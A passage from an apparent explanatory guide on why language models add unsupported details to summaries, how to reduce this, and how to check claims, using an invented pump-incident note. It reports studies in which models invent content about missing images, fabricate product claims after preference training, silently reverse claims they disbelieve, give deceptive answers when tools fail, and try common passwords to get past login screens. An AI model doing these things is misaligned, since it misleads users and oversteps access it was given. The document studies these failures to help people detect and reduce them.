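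Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With N training examples, a share s of questions that appear only once with an answer, and at least E wrong answers to each question, their bound is:

> error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so E is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate is at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With only a million examples, the last term subtracted grows to 0.118, and the lower bound drops to about 8%.

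Simulations support the theory. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples worsened the model's calibration and, in some cases, halved its hallucinations. *Innovation* (2026) proves that a calibrated model must give some probability to statements outside its training data whenever that data is missing any facts.

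The theory applies to models straight after general training, and Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. The theory does not explain invented references, one of the best-known errors. Real publications appear many times in catalogues and on web pages, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

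The theorem explains even less about source-based tasks. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must add material to a summary, because a checker could compare each draft with the source and reject the bad ones. So the theorem doesn't explain why the model offered a cause for the pump's failure, though it does suggest that when a model relies on memory for a rare detail, the detail will often be wrong.

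### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues have a second argument, about scoring. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

- **Guess:** p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- **Abstain:** 0

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for abstaining, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A birthday picked at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

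A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t) points. For t = 75% that is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 3-point penalty | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
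| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

The arithmetic is undisputed, but the step from test scores to model behaviour is weaker, because Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment that trains the same model under both kinds of scoring. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) provides some support. It follows models based on Llama and Mistral through successive stages of training. Reinforcement learning with an automatic right-or-wrong check increased the number of confident errors, as the argument predicts. But the preference training before it also increased them without using right-or-wrong grading, so such grading can't be the only cause. Together, the two stages multiplied confident errors by up to 13.7.

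The argument also applies less well to summaries than to quiz questions. A model that can't answer a question has to guess or admit ignorance, but a model summarising the operator's note can leave out the cause. Guessing the cause would raise the summary's score only if the scorer prefers fuller summaries.

### Do people reward detail?

Preference training adjusts a model towards the answers people rate higher. It often uses a second model, called a *reward model*, which learns to predict people's choices and then scores new answers in their place. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

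*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a survey of 1,396 people who then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Before rating, participants put the importance of factual answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average. Yet their ratings were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and the language of refusal, which the survey had not asked about, as with the text measures meant to capture the surveyed qualities. The data can't show whether length itself led to higher ratings. The ratings also date from late 2023, when the median answer in the study was only 57 words.

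In a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, rewarding chat models only for length reproduced most of the improvement that preference training brings, according to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes models' wordiness to training them to match the average preference of many raters, which favours longer answers than some users want.

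Longer answers do not necessarily contain more specific detail. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human raters and found that the reward models scored jargon and vague statements too highly. Some of the drift in model output therefore comes from the reward model rather than from the people whose choices it imitates. The finding also casts doubt on the idea that preference training always favours precise detail over vague wording.

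Longer answers contain more errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the share of correct claims in biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longest biographies contain more than eight times as many false claims as the shortest.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured the effects of rewarding completeness directly in training. For each question, they had other models write a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. They then trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with different rewards. A claim is "supported" here if the supplied document backs it up or, when there was no document, if reliable world knowledge does.

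| Reward in training | Answers with every sentence supported | Claims per answer | Coverage of the checklist (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4% | 16.0 | 0.459 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 11.7 | 0.334 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 36.0 | 0.546 |

A second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, behaved the same way. The number of claims can explain the fall from 21.4% to 9.7%, even if the model became no more careless. If each claim had the same independent chance of being supported, a rate of 21.4% for 16 claims would imply about 3% for 36. The calculation is crude, since the figures average several tests, but it suggests that the longer answers failed more often because they contained more claims that could be unsupported. Wang and colleagues likewise report that support for individual claims changed much less during training than the other measures did.

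Conversely, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models trained against hallucination learned to avoid it by giving less information. These experiments show that rewarding coverage produces more claims, but they don't show that human raters reward coverage as strongly, because models wrote and applied the checklists.

The closest match to an unverifiable addition comes from a simulated shop in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). An assistant with a table of product features advised a shopper who could see only the price. In some cases the table did not say whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted. A small Llama model claimed that it did in 20.9% of those cases before preference training, and in 84.5% after training for immediate user satisfaction. The share of cases in which the assistant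 treated the feature as unknown fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

This is strong evidence that such training *can* produce additions, because the same model changed so much. It's weaker evidence about commercial assistants, since the models were small, the reward was satisfaction at the moment of sale, and a sales pitch gives more reason to please than an incident report does.

### Internal signs of knowing

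A model might make these claims because it has come to believe them, or because it no longer ties what it says to what it believes. "Belief" here means something measurable. Liang and colleagues put the claim to the model as a multiple-choice question and took the probability of its answer as the belief. They then defined an index of indifference to truth:

> index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its explicit claims. An index near 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs, or consistently reverse them, and an index near 1 means that the two have little to do with each other.

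After preference training, the association between the assistant's claims and the product table fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting what it knew, rather than confused about the products. They measured its beliefs by multiple-choice probabilities, and another method might give a different answer.

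In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for a mechanism by tracing the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered questions about people. They found features, meaning recurring patterns of activity, that favour declining to answer and are active by default. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress these default features. The name "Michael Jordan" triggered this suppression, and the model answered "basketball". The model declined to answer about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, until the researchers artificially switched on the familiarity features. It then said that Batkin played chess.

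The mechanism can also fail without intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall one of his papers. The intervention makes the causal claim credible, but the study covers only one model and a few prompts.

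*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports tests on ten open models from five families. Strengthening an internal signal up to threefold lowered the rate of wrongly committing to an answer in all ten, so the signal has some influence on whether a model answers. The size of the effect varied widely. One Qwen model's rate fell from 38.0% to 14.7%, while a Gemma model's fell only from 43.3% to 40.9%. At a factor of 1,000, most of the models were back near their original rates.

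These studies concern questions about people and facts, not summaries. If familiarity suppresses caution, a model may not be cautious enough with the pump note, because pumps, trips and overheating are all familiar from training. The model still can't know from its training what happened to P-204 that night.

### When the model disbelieves its source

In the cases so far, the model added details the source lacked. A source can also conflict with a model's beliefs. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies this using FaithConflict, a dataset of 940 pairs of documents. Each document averages about 264 words and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair share the same wording, except that the claim agrees with what models believe in one and conflicts with it in the other. Models summarised each document in one sentence, and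 a model judge decided whether the summary reported the claim as written. A summary that did so and added a separate, open disclaimer also counted as faithful.

The main measure is the *faithfulness gap*:

> gap = faithfulness rate on agreeing documents − faithfulness rate on conflicting documents

A gap of zero means the model reports both kinds equally well. All the models had a positive gap when asked directly for a summary, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. For Tulu-3 70B, whose developers released its intermediate versions, the gap rose from 4.2 points after training on example responses to 31.2 points after preference training with DPO. For the 8B version, it rose from 6.3 to 26.1.

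The errors were also harder to notice after preference training. On documents about safety-related topics, such as health misinformation, Tulu-3 70B's summaries reversed the claim with no sign of the change in 6.2% of cases before preference training and 46.9% after. Hedging, which a reader could notice, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

FaithConflict mostly measures altered content, which Zahraei and colleagues distinguish from the fabrication of absent content. The two overlap when a model inserts evaluative words. For example, a summary that says a study "falsely claimed" something adds a judgment that the source doesn't contain.

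Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data label faithful summaries of objectionable claims as the worse answers. Their tests partly support this. When they rebuilt the pairs to mark faithful summaries as the better answers and repeated only the DPO stage, the gap in their model halved from 21.6 to 10.7 points. But removing the safety data lowered the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. The Tulu reward model also scored faithful summaries higher overall, though less reliably on safety topics (78.6% of pairs) than on subjective ones (97.4%). Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of DPO from the effect of the preference data.

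Models also show internal signs of the conflict. In Gemma-3 27B, the difference between the internal representations of conflicting and agreeing documents lay almost entirely along a single direction. Removing that direction restored a faithful summary in 11 of 12 failures, which came from a small set of 30 safety documents.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, September 2026) found a much smaller effect of false input on faithfulness. The researchers asked nine open models to write sentences from short structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. Some sets of facts were true, some were made false by swapping names or dates, and some used invented names. One model judge scored faithfulness from 1 to 5, and its average score was only 0.049 lower for false facts than for true ones. Another model judge put the difference at 0.177,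 which would have looked like a clear effect. Kochelka and colleagues trusted the first judge because it agreed better with human raters, but even that judge was more generous towards true inputs, by more than 0.049.

Smaller models added unsupported information more often when they took the input to be false or fictional. Among medium-sized models, 1.3% of outputs contained such additions for input the model took to be true, 2.2% for input it took to be false, and 2.4% for input it took to be fictional. For the smallest models, the figures were 3.6%, 7.2% and 12.8%. The large models stayed below 1% in every case. In one error, a model replaced a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain with the historically correct 1620, despite an instruction to preserve every value.

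The two studies differ in ways that could explain the contrast. FaithConflict uses claims that models have firm beliefs about, and many of those claims touch on topics where developers train models to be cautious. The Czech and Slovak facts were obscure. Even the best model correctly classified them as true, false or fictional only 54% of the time, so the models had little knowledge with which to override a source.

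FaithConflict supports the same conclusion, since the gap it measured was near zero on subjective topics where models have no confident belief. A model has no belief about the temperature of P-204 on 3 March, so disbelief probably doesn't explain why it added "because of overheating". Disbelief is more likely to affect a note that records something a model takes to be impossible, such as a pump running for an hour with its inlet valve shut.

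## Getting a model to add less

A user can change what goes into a request, and a developer can also change how the model picks its words and what its training rewards. Most of these measures make the text shorter, vaguer or slower to produce, and none removes every addition. The first step is to check that the source reached the model, because an instruction to stick to the source is useless if the model doesn't have it.

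### Confirming that the source arrived

When an upload fails or a scan has no readable text, the model has a request but nothing to base an answer on. OpenAI tested this situation by removing every chart from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

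The improvement did not last. When OpenAI tested two later models, it separated prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones. The table gives the share of questions each model answered despite the missing chart.

| Model | Lenient prompts | Strict prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 54.0% | 88.8% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to the strict format rules, which GPT-5.2 followed instead of admitting that the chart was missing. That explains the gap between 54% and 88.8%, but not the rise from 34.1% to 54% on lenient prompts. OpenAI published only one figure for GPT-5, so the jump from 9% to 34% may partly reflect a different mix of prompts. A fixed format should include a permitted value for missing information. For example, a field for the length of an outage should accept "not stated" as well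 as a number.

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues found the same behaviour in models from several companies. They asked questions about images in 20 fields, from medicine to everyday photographs, without supplying the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described visual details, such as number plates and expiry dates, more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators often add to prompts, most models did so 90–100% of the time. When repeatedly asked to diagnose patients from missing scans and skin photographs, Gemini 3 Pro reported disease more often than it reported a normal result or declined.

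A model can answer correctly without having received the source. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used tests, four models kept, on average, 70–80% of their usual accuracy using the questions alone. The researchers suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image, since a model whose answers barely change is not using it. The same comparison works for documents. A quicker check is to ask the model for the last sentence of the attachment and look for it in the file. This also shows whether the system cut the document short.

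The check is still necessary with newer models. Anthropic's own test, described in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, has two sets of 500 prompts. One set requires tools that the model doesn't have, and the other refers to missing material, such as attachments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 invents inputs less often than earlier Claude models. That result comes from simulated conversations, and Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for context much less than GPT-5.2 did and handled possible gaps in the information less well.

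### Telling the model to stay within the source

People usually instruct the model to use only the passage, to avoid inferences, and to say so if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The model predicts each word from text that includes this instruction, which makes an answer based only on the passage more likely but can't guarantee one.

Instructions don't prevent all additions. In Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues' comparison of models with human writers, automatic checkers found no support for about a quarter of the models' content even when the prompt ruled out outside information. The researchers didn't run the same prompts without that instruction, so the scores don't measure how much it helped.

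Asking a model to report a gap works only if the model detects it. The AbstentionBench question set includes many questions with no proper answer, some because they lack necessary details. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5's thinking version identified 53% of the questions it should decline, and o3 identified 44%.

Paying for a version that reasons longer may not help. The Decoder (2026) reports results from BullshitBench, a set of nonsensical questions. GPT-5.5 objected to about 45% of them, but GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power to reason, objected to about 35%. Peter Gostev of the evaluation company Arena.ai thinks models often use the extra time to rationalise the nonsense. Accepting a false premise is a different error from filling a gap, but a prompt like "Summarise why the pump overheated" can lead to both.

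Telling the model what is missing is safer. Asadi and colleagues asked a model about images that were missing. Accuracy was markedly lower when they told the model the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they implied the image was present. They think that telling the model made it more conservative. If the same holds for text, "The note does not record a cause" should work better than "Do not infer a cause". The drawback is lower accuracy, because a more cautious model also withholds some correct guesses.

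Strict wording can also remove useful content. Taken literally, "Do not infer" would stop a model from calculating that the pump was out of service for fifteen minutes. Adding "You may calculate from figures in the note" allows the duration but still excludes an inferred cause.

### Collecting quotations first

A developer can have the model first copy out the passages that matter, then write from them without seeing the rest of the source. For the pump note, the first step might produce "tripped at 02:10 on 3 March", "Operator restarted it at 02:25" and "No injury".

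A simple text search can check the first step. A program can reject any quotation that doesn't appear in the source, without having to judge what the quotation means. If the source was never provided, no quotation will match.

The second step has no such protection. Even with three accurate quotations, the model can still draw on its parametric knowledge and add "because of overheating". The quotations do make the addition easier to spot, especially if the source is forty pages long and the quotations fill only one. For a three-sentence note, the extra step helps very little.

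The main drawback is that the summary can't include anything the first step misses. A quotation can also be too short. If the operator had written "No injury reported so far", the words "No injury" would pass the text search and still mislead the reader. A person checking the quotations should read the surrounding text. These points follow from how the method works, and a team would need to try it on its own documents to find out how many additions it removes.

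### Choosing a less specific claim

A model that isn't sure of a precise detail may still be right about a broader one. Suppose someone asks when a small-town bridge opened, without supplying a document. The probabilities in the table are invented, and more precise answers earn more points. The last column deducts three points for a wrong answer.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Points if right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, 3-point penalty |
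|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 1931 | 20% | 3 | 0.60 | −1.80 |
| 1931 | 55% | 2 | 1.10 | −0.25 |
| Early 1930s | 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The right level of detail depends on how much harm an error would do. If mistakes carry no penalty, the year is the best answer, but with the penalty, the broad answer is best and the other two are worse than not answering.

A developer can estimate the probabilities by asking the model the same question ten times. If nine answers fall in the early 1930s but only five give 1931, "the early 1930s" is the safer answer. This measures the model's consistency, though, and a model can make the same mistake all ten times.

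The method suits background knowledge better than source-based writing. "Because of a mechanical fault" is more likely to be true than "because of overheating", but the operator's note supports neither. An electrical problem could also have tripped the pump, so the sentence has to leave out the cause to match the note.

Wording that is too broad is impossible to check. Nobody can disprove that a bridge opened "some time ago", and a reader who needs the year can't tell whether the model could have given a good estimate.

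### Favouring words that the source makes likely

Developers who run a model themselves can adjust how it chooses each word. In 2023, Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed *context-aware decoding*, which runs the model with and without the source and favours the words that the source makes more likely. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) cites it as an effective way to reduce hallucination when a model writes from supplied text.

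The method works on *logits*, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. For each candidate word:

> new score = (1 + α) × logit with the source − α × logit without the source

Both runs include the user's request and the text written so far. The setting α controls the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the model writes as usual. In terms of probabilities, the new probability of each word is proportional to:

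> (probability with the source)^(1 + α) ÷ (probability without the source)^α

Suppose a summary so far reads "The pump tripped at 02:10" and the next word is either "because" or "and". The probabilities in this example are made up, and α is 1.

| Next word | Without the note | With the note | Calculation | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| because | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50² ÷ 0.70 = 0.357 | 0.30 |
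| and | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50² ÷ 0.30 = 0.833 | 0.70 |

Reports about pump failures often give a cause, so "because" is likely without the note. The note makes "because" less likely, and the method lowers its probability further, from 0.50 to 0.30. The model becomes more likely to continue with the restart, which the note does record.

The same arithmetic can also make an addition more likely when the source suggests it. In the earlier invented example, an article that mentioned only "Mr Juncker" raised the probability of his full title and name from 0.10 to 0.66. If the whole phrase is treated as one word, context-aware decoding with α at 1 would raise it again, to about 0.97. The increase is welcome for Juncker's title and name, but a conversation about blood sugar could make an unsupported diagnosis of diabetes more likely in the same way. The method works best against additions that the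 model would have made regardless of the source.

Running the model twice for each word roughly doubles the computing work. The developer also needs access to the model's raw scores, which ordinary chat services don't give their users. A high α exaggerates small differences between the runs, which can make the wording awkward and push out useful background.

### Training models to add less

Lakara and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase trained small models to prefer faithful summaries. They took good summaries and used a language model to make damaged copies, first replacing names and other entities with false ones, then rewriting some sentences to add information that the source lacked. They trained the small models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using the original as the preferred answer and the damaged copy as the rejected one.

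For each pair, DPO tries to reduce this quantity:

> loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(good) ÷ P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) ÷ P₀(bad))])

P is the probability that the model in training assigns to a summary, and P₀ is the probability that the starting model assigned to it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the starting model. The loss falls as the good summary gains probability relative to the damaged one.

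The table shows results for four sizes of Qwen2.5, in billions of parameters. A model judge rated completeness, and higher numbers are better throughout.

| Size | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Completeness before | Completeness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 2.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 3.30 | 3.80 |

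Completeness hardly fell at any size, so these models didn't become more faithful by leaving things out. Faithfulness improved less in larger models, partly because the largest had little room to improve. For the two larger models, ordinary training on the good summaries gave the same faithfulness scores as DPO, so the damaged copies made little difference.

The type of damage mattered for the smallest model. Pairs with only false names gave a faithfulness score of 0.71, compared with 0.73 from training without damaged copies. Adding light rewriting with unsupported details raised the score to 0.77, but heavy rewriting brought it back to 0.71. Lakara and colleagues think that models trained on heavily rewritten copies learn to recognise the style of the preferred summary instead of its faithfulness. Zahraei and colleagues found that DPO made models less faithful to claims they disbelieved,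 so DPO can increase or decrease faithfulness, depending on which answers the pairs mark as better.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit when it couldn't do a task, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its attempts. OpenAI says it removed important content from requests, disabled tools and set impossible programming tasks, then rewarded the model for admitting failure. When browsing tools were broken, GPT-5's thinking version gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. On coding tasks, the rates were 17% for GPT-5's thinking version and 47% for o3.

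These tests closely resemble the training tasks, and GPT-5 differs from o3 in other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the reward. A missing chart is also easier to notice than one missing fact in an otherwise complete note.

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, makes it easier to see whether a model has learned to say less. OpenAI reports the shares of right and wrong answers without web access. The last column is the remainder, which should be mostly questions the model declined to answer.

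| Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking, mini version | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |

The small GPT-5 model stopped answering about half the questions, so it gave about a third as many wrong answers as its predecessor. Its accuracy fell by only two points. The large model changed much less. When Wang and colleagues rewarded their model only for how well its longer answers were supported, it also wrote less, but it covered fewer of the points a good answer needed.

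Later training can reverse this caution. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Training can also reward guessing by accident. A few of Mythos 5.1's computer-use exercises rewarded the model for trying common passwords when it reached a login screen and hadn't been given one. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 and all the other production Claude models tried to get past such screens every time. Because earlier models did this too, the exercises in Mythos 5.1's training can't fully explain the behavior.

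### Revising the draft

Someone who can't retrain a model can still ask it to correct its own draft. Two well-known methods, *Chain-of-Verification* (CoVe) and *Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision* (RARR), use the same steps:

1. Take the first draft.
2. Write questions that would test its statements.
3. Answer those questions from the model's own knowledge, a web search or a supplied document.
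4. Rewrite the draft to fit the answers.

Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025), in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, compared the two methods on 819 news summaries from a collection with deliberately planted errors. GPT-4o mini revised the summaries, and a model judge scored each revision for factuality. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

| Evidence used for the answers | CoVe | RARR |
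|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 45 | 62 |
| Short extracts from Bing | 46 | 60 |
| Short extracts from Google | 50 | 56 |
| The original news article | 63 | 67 |

The original article gave the best results for both methods. Vladika and colleagues conclude that effective correction needs an external search, but their factuality scores support this only weakly. RARR scored higher with the model's own knowledge than with any of the three search engines, although the Bing extracts raised its score for overall quality. Passages from full web pages often brought irrelevant material into the revised summaries.

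CoVe often added new information while correcting errors. In one damaged summary, biologists were studying an image from the James Webb Space Telescope. CoVe removed the biologists but added the telescope's purpose and a list of the subjects it is used to study. In a summary about the arrest of the founder of Ozy Media, CoVe added that the company had closed and that its chairman had stepped down. Its output also included the founder's arrest and, two sentences later, a statement that there was no news of an arrest.

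RARR usually stayed closer to the draft than CoVe did. Vladika and colleagues attribute this to the six worked examples in RARR's prompt; CoVe's has none. The methods' instructions also differ in other ways, so the examples may not be the only reason. Twenty-five people rated revisions of ten summaries and preferred RARR's, which averaged 0.68 against 0.54 for CoVe's.

The planted errors were mostly changed names and relationships, so the results apply more to contradictions than to unsupported additions. A web search could even make an addition look better supported. A search for why pumps trip will return pages about overheating, but those pages aren't evidence of what happened to P-204. For a source-based text, the reviser should use only the original source as evidence, and its instructions should allow it to delete or correct statements but not add any. The extra steps also take time,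 and a reviser may delete a true statement because it missed the passage that supports it.

### Expressing uncertainty and marking background

Deleting every doubtful statement would also remove many true ones, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) estimates how many. Its argument depends on the difference between two properties of a model's confidence. *Calibration* means that answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. *Discrimination* means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

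Discrimination can be measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect discrimination scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Published results for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with a score of 0.71, a model with a 25% error rate had to discard 52% of its correct answers to bring that rate down to 5%.

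Out of 100 answers, that model starts with 75 right and 25 wrong. It keeps only 36 of the right ones, and about two wrong ones if the 5% target applies to the answers it still gives. With a score of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its correct answers. It would lose less than 5% only with a score of 0.95 or more, which Yona and colleagues say no current method reaches on such questions.

Some researchers propose that models still give answers they are uncertain about, but word them as uncertain. The wording should match how likely the model is to give the same answer if asked again. They would also define a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge would no longer count. They use the word *metacognition* for a model's ability to recognise its own uncertainty and act on it, for example by searching. They accept that current models do this poorly and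 that some errors would remain, because a model can be confident and wrong.

The proposal fits short factual questions, which are the paper's main subject, better than reports based on a source. A model's answers can be consistent even when it is guessing. It might give overheating as the cause of the pump's failure every time, simply because overheating is a familiar cause. The rule would then let it sound confident, even though it has no information about that night.

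The new definition also changes how many statements count as hallucinations without making any of them true. Someone who reuses a sentence in another report may also drop a hedge such as "probably".

For source-based writing, it helps more to mark where a statement came from. The prompt can ask for separate sections:

> **From the operator's note:** Pump P-204 tripped at 02:10 on 3 March. The operator restarted it at 02:25. No one was injured. The cause was not recorded.
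>
> **Background, not from the note:** Overheating is a common reason pumps trip.

This keeps the general fact about pumps but no longer presents it as a finding about P-204. A hurried reader may still take the background as a hint about the cause, and the marking is lost if someone copies a sentence without its heading.

The model may also put a statement under the wrong heading. A program can look for such mistakes by checking whether the words appear in the source, the clue that worked best for Cao and colleagues. It would list every name, number and technical term in the first section that the note doesn't contain. It would flag "centrifugal" and "overheating" but miss an addition made entirely from words in the note, such as "The operator tripped the pump".

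## Checking a text claim by claim

To catch an error like "The operator tripped the pump", a person has to compare the meaning of each statement with the source. This is slow, but it works for any text that has a source, and several well-known automatic scores are based on the same method.

### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a statement s as *attributable* to a passage P if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". If an operator's note records that pump P-204 tripped at 02:10 but doesn't mention overheating, "the pump tripped at 02:10" passes this test and "the pump overheated" fails. The test measures whether a statement is faithful to the passage, not whether it is true.

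Claim-by-claim checking works only on a statement whose meaning is clear without its surroundings. In one example, a user learns from a chatbot that George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968, and then asks how old he was at the time. The chatbot answers, "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence alone, because "he" could be anyone. Adding the name isn't enough, because Harrison was 25 for only one year of his life. The checkable version is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A Wikipedia passage gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and confirms the release date. The statement passes because his age follows from those two dates, even though the passage doesn't mention it.

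Background knowledge causes disputes more often than simple arithmetic does. Suppose a source gives the running times of three films, which add up to 558 minutes, and a summary gives 558 minutes as the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. To confirm the summary's claim, a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a hard case. A team of checkers should agree on how to handle such cases before starting.

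The researchers trained nine annotators and had five of them judge each text. The annotators first said whether they could understand the text without seeing its source. They then read the source and said whether it supported everything in the text. The researchers hid the source at first because readers who can see it tend to fill gaps in an unclear text without noticing. Someone checking a summary in an office can take the same precaution by reading the summary before opening the file.

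Across four collections of texts, pairs of annotators agreed about support 88–92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.69 and 0.79. Two of the researchers also judged 50 texts from each of two collections and settled their differences by discussion. The annotators agreed with these expert judgements less often than with each other, 86% of the time for news summaries and 78% for chatbot answers.

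The experts were usually stricter than the annotators. One answer named "john mayer" where the source passage had only "mayer". The annotators accepted it, but the experts didn't, because the passage alone doesn't establish that "mayer" is John Mayer. Annotators and experts agreed no better than chance on whether a news summary was understandable at all. People with the same training can agree with one another and still all be too lenient.

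### From sentence to label

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Make each sentence stand alone. Replace "he" and "it" with names, and add any date or condition that the sentence takes from its surroundings.
2. Split the sentence into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that someone can check separately.
3. Search the source for each claim and copy the supporting words next to it. Read the lines around them too, because a qualification may follow.
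4. Give each claim one of the five labels in the table below. If the source doesn't settle the claim, try other records before choosing "undeterminable", and write down where you looked.
5. Keep, correct, delete, source or mark the claim, according to the rule that the team has set for additions.

| Label | Meaning | Usual action |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source states or implies the claim | Keep it |
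| Contradicted | The source conflicts with the claim | Correct or delete it |
| Confirmed elsewhere | The source is silent, but another record confirms the claim | Name that record, or delete the claim |
| Refuted elsewhere | The source is silent, but another record shows that the claim is false | Delete it |
| Undeterminable | No available record settles the claim | Delete it, or mark the gap ("cause not recorded") |

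Most mistakes in splitting come from words that connect one fact to another. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. Evidence may confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that one strengthened the other. Similarly, a temperature log might show that P-204 ran hot on 3 March, and the note shows that it tripped, but together they wouldn't prove that heat caused the trip, so the causal link expressed by "because" needs a separate claim.

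Splitting can also change what a sentence means. *VetScore* (2026), a method for scoring answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual check of 120 text segments that a program had split into claims. Eleven of the splits had faults, mostly minor, and in five the meaning had shifted slightly. Quickly comparing each list of claims with its original sentence should catch most of these faults.

### Scoring the pump summary

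The summary of the pump incident contains six claims: "Centrifugal pump P-204 tripped at 02:10 on 3 March because of overheating. The operator restarted it at 02:25 in line with site procedure. There were no injuries."

| Claim | Evidence | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-204 is a centrifugal pump | Equipment register | Confirmed elsewhere | Name the register |
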